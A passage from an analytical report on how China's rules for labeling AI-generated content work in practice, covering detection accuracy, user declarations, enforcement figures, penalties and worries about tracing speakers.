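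Calculating a compliance rate requires the number of published posts that should have carried a notice, which Yu does not give. Both totals would also rise if people made more AI content, and they did. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) put the output of AI audio and video clips in 2025 at more than 2 billion, 14 times the previous year's.

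The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee conducted the survey one month after the rules took effect. It found that 76.4 percent of respondents had clearly noticed more labels and 60 percent thought labels helped them identify AI content. Yu does not say how many people answered, how the secretariat chose them or what it asked. The committee also publishes the practice guides on labeling, so it has a stake in the result.

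The first finding is plausible anyway, because platforms had just added the labels. The second finding shows only what people believe. To learn whether labels help, researchers would have to show people real and AI-generated posts, with and without labels, and count their mistakes.

Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) also cites a finding by a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent. This increase could do harm as well as good, since a more skeptical public may also doubt real footage.

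### Can platforms verify what people upload?

An anonymous lawyer whose views Geopolitechs reported in March 2025 raised the main technical doubts. Metadata and watermarks were still developing, and the lawyer thought much would depend on how well they resisted tampering, whether different companies' systems could read them, and whether platforms and regulators had reliable tools for recognizing AI content.

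The regulator has a good answer on compatibility within China, where every generation service must write the same metadata entry. Its answer on tampering is weaker. The optional security fields can reveal changes to the entry, but they are part of it, so removing the whole entry removes them too. Content from foreign tools may never have had a Chinese label.

In a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Qian (2026) found that metadata is often lost in ordinary handling. In early June 2026, Qian still saw many unlabeled videos that were clearly AI-generated on WeChat and on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app also known as RedNote. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes similar videos, including AI-generated ancient towns and clips that mix real and generated footage. These observations show that some unlabeled content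 gets through, but they don't measure how much, and they omit any AI-generated videos that the observer mistook for real ones.

Mixed content is especially hard for software to detect. According to Qian, commercial detectors scored 91 percent on fully AI-generated images but 55 percent on real images that AI had partly altered. Platforms also mistake human work for AI. Writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms have flagged work they wrote themselves, and some digital artists have livestreamed themselves drawing to prove that they made their work.

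Experts in China share some of these doubts. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing center in Gansu, told Xinhua that platforms apply different standards and differ in their ability to detect AI, so one may miss content that another would label. Jiang Yanshuang of Beijing Normal University called the technology on most platforms fragile.

An independent audit of Chinese platforms could measure the problem, but nobody seems to have published one. It could follow the method used by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. An Indicator reporter made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, posted them on five platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, and found the labeling "inconsistent and often underwhelming".

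Testers in China would face a legal problem if they uploaded AI content without declaring it, because Article 10 requires users to declare it. They could instead declare every file and check the wording of the platform's notice. "Is AI-generated" would mean that the platform had found the metadata, and "may be" would mean that it had relied on the declaration. Testing whether platforms catch undeclared content would probably require the CAC's permission. Any audit should also include genuine footage, to count false alarms.

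Qian points out that China has no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI content, only a vague and voluntary practice guide. The EU's code of practice covers error rates but sets no thresholds either.

### Do users declare?

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted a video showing an AI-generated car as his "new Maybach". People congratulated him, and then old friends called to ask for loans. Wang told Xinhua that nobody would have believed the video a month later, once the Measures applied. That assumes either that the generator's label would have reached the platform or that Wang would have declared the video as AI-generated, even though doing so would have ruined the joke.

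Many people who had more to gain than Wang did not declare their AI content. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labeling became mandatory. The violations included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures, so we can learn little from the totals about ordinary users who post an AI landscape and forget to declare it.

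Xiaohongshu added its own sanction that week. It would limit the reach of AI posts that users had not declared, according to Dou (2026) in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*. The backlash concerned realistic videos from Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance model. The threat works only if the platform can find the undeclared posts. A user who expects to escape detection and thinks an AI label puts viewers off still has a reason not to declare a post.

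The regulator's strongest reply is the compulsory labeling step for short videos that it introduced in May 2026. CCTV News listed the six options:

- fictional or dramatized content
- AI-generated content
- marketing information
- reposted content
- personal opinion
- no label required

The last option is for videos of real life, and viewers do not see it. China Daily reported that platforms must also check new videos and review old ones in batches.

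The order makes it much harder for uploaders to forget, but its categories overlap. An AI-generated advertisement fits at least two of them. An uploader who picked "marketing information" would seem to satisfy the order without telling viewers that AI had made the video, though Article 10 would still require the AI declaration.

CCTV tried the new step on 12 platforms that had been testing it since March. Ten had it in place by early June. The shopping site JD.com and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao still let the reporter post with one click. CCTV checked only whether the options appeared, not whether people chose truthfully.

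The order and the trial that preceded it both cover staged fiction as well as AI, so their totals do not measure AI labeling. The table compares the trial's results, published in MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), with later figures from Xinhua and from a CAC notice of July 10, 2026.

| Source and period | Videos removed | Accounts penalized | Labels added or corrected |
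|---|---|---|---|
| MLex: about a month to March 2026, six platforms | Over 37,000 | Over 3,400 | Over 600,000 |
| Xinhua: January to May 2026 | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 | Not reported |
| CAC: nearly two months to July 2026, major platforms | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 | Over 1.275 million |

None of the examples in the July notice mentions AI. They include accounts that posed as a single father delivering food with his child, staged quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law, and made up a rescue by a Bentley driver. The 1.275 million labels that platforms added or corrected in two months equal about 1 percent of one day's video uploads across the Chinese internet, which Qian puts at more than 130 million. Nobody knows how many other uploads needed a label added or corrected.

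Counting the labels on videos with AI-related hashtags would be a better test. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labeling under EU law, cites a 2025 study of such videos by Kuipers. Only 52 percent on YouTube Shorts and 38 percent on TikTok carried the platform's AI label. These creators had already mentioned AI in a hashtag, so neglect probably explains more of the missing labels than deceit does. A similar count of Douyin videos posted since the order would show whether the required step has fixed the neglect, but it would miss people who hide their use of AI.

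### How light are the rules in practice?

Omitting a label can bring punishment, even if adding one costs little. Article 13 requires the cyberspace, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under existing laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. An authority that finds a missing label must therefore identify a higher-ranking rule that the same conduct breaks and apply that rule's penalty.

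This is straightforward when a face-swapping service omits visible labels, because the deep synthesis provisions also require them. It is harder when a user fails to declare a harmless AI picture, because those provisions make that label optional. Experts told Xinhua in February 2026 that the penalties still needed to be clearer.

The best-known case so far involves ByteDance. On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced action over three of its products: the video editor Jianying, the AI character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Inspectors found that they failed to label AI content effectively. According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problems, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible. Neither Jiang nor TechNode mentions a fine. The CAC cited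 the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 interim measures on generative AI as well as the Measures, as Article 13 would suggest.

A small company in Sichuan fared worse, because the authorities ordered its mini-program offline. The program, a small app inside WeChat, offered AI chat and image generation. According to the CAC's notice of September 15, 2026, it lacked visible labels, metadata labels and labels on exported files. The company had also skipped a required security assessment.

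Six of the ten cases in that notice led to fines, all for failures of network security or for mishandling data or personal information. The Sichuan company paid no reported fine but lost its product. In the tenth case, which is roughly comparable, a Jiangsu company had also skipped its security assessment, but the CAC did not accuse it of labeling failures and gave it a warning and an order to correct the problem. Missing labels may therefore explain the harsher penalty in Sichuan, though two cases are too few to be sure.

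The largest totals come from a campaign against AI misuse of all kinds. By September 2, 2026, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. A correctly labeled video could still be removed on these grounds, so the 5.61 million figure doesn't measure how many items lacked labels.

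The campaign matters more because it pushed platforms beyond what the Measures require. Detection is optional under the Measures, but Beijing's regulators directed platforms to upgrade their review systems. Xinhua lists ten major platforms that strengthened detection, including Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Phone makers' app stores rechecked apps they had already listed, although Article 7 requires a check only at the application stage. A large platform that did only the required minimum would be taking a risk.

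The text of the Measures seems to have stayed the same, since in September 2026 the CAC was still describing the Sichuan company's failures in the terms of Articles 4 and 5. The new duties have come from other documents, mainly the May order and the broadcasting regulator's rules for micro-dramas. Zhang Xiaowen (2026), a commentator for the state website China.com.cn, writes that short videos must now show an AI label within the first three seconds, at a size of at least 5 percent of the frame's width. Zhang has probably misdescribed the existing rule, because the labeling standard bases the size on the frame's shortest side and neither Xinhua nor CCTV mentions a change.

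The official was right that the labels themselves are cheap, but how much companies spend on detection, review and dealing with inspectors is unknown. Figures from small companies would help settle the dispute, as would penalty decisions that state the legal basis and the amount of any fine.

### Protecting the public or tracing speakers?

Defenders of the Measures speak openly about tracing. The engineer Zhang Zhen wants AI to be "auditable, supervised, and traceable" (Geopolitechs' translation). Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, expects a national monitoring platform to support the system, though none of the Measures' 14 articles creates one. Yu says labels already help settle intellectual property questions, expose forged evidence in court and stop buyers from using fake pictures to claim refunds.

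Defenders of the labeling rules deny that the rules hold back legitimate use. After the ByteDance case, Xinhua wrote that "labeling restores transparency without stifling innovation." Zhang Xiaowen argues that the rules target malicious fakery and protect the public's right to know.

Critics have written less about the Measures as a means of controlling speech. Qian comes closest by warning of "a chilling effect on human creators wrongly flagged as AI", but that concerns mistakes rather than censorship. The regulator's other work gives stronger reason for worry. In February 2026 the CAC began a holiday campaign against AI misuse, misinformation and "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026). Its targets included posts that "fanned fears about getting married or having children", according to AFP's *China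 cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026).

In June the regulator penalized accounts for AI-made false stories about the military. It objected that they had misled the public and damaged the military's image, according to Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*. An honest label might have resolved the objection about deception, but the objection about the military's image could apply just as well to labeled satire.

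The two purposes also depend on different parts of the label, since viewers need only the visible notice and investigators need the content number in the metadata. Article 12 does not limit service providers' help to cases of fraud or impersonation, so investigators could use the number to trace someone who mocked an official as well as a swindler.

Still, the Measures may add less to the state's power than either side assumes. The police found Xu, who invented the gambling story, within four days in March 2025, before any of these labels were compulsory. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that labels had cut tracing time in one cross-border case of AI-made fake news from an average of 72 hours to 12. Xinhua does not explain how an average applies to a single case, or what other evidence the investigators had.

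A published count of tracing requests, with the reason for each and whether a court reviewed it, would be better evidence. A case in which the CAC punished someone for a correctly labeled AI video that deceived nobody would also be useful evidence, because it would show that the label did not protect the speaker.
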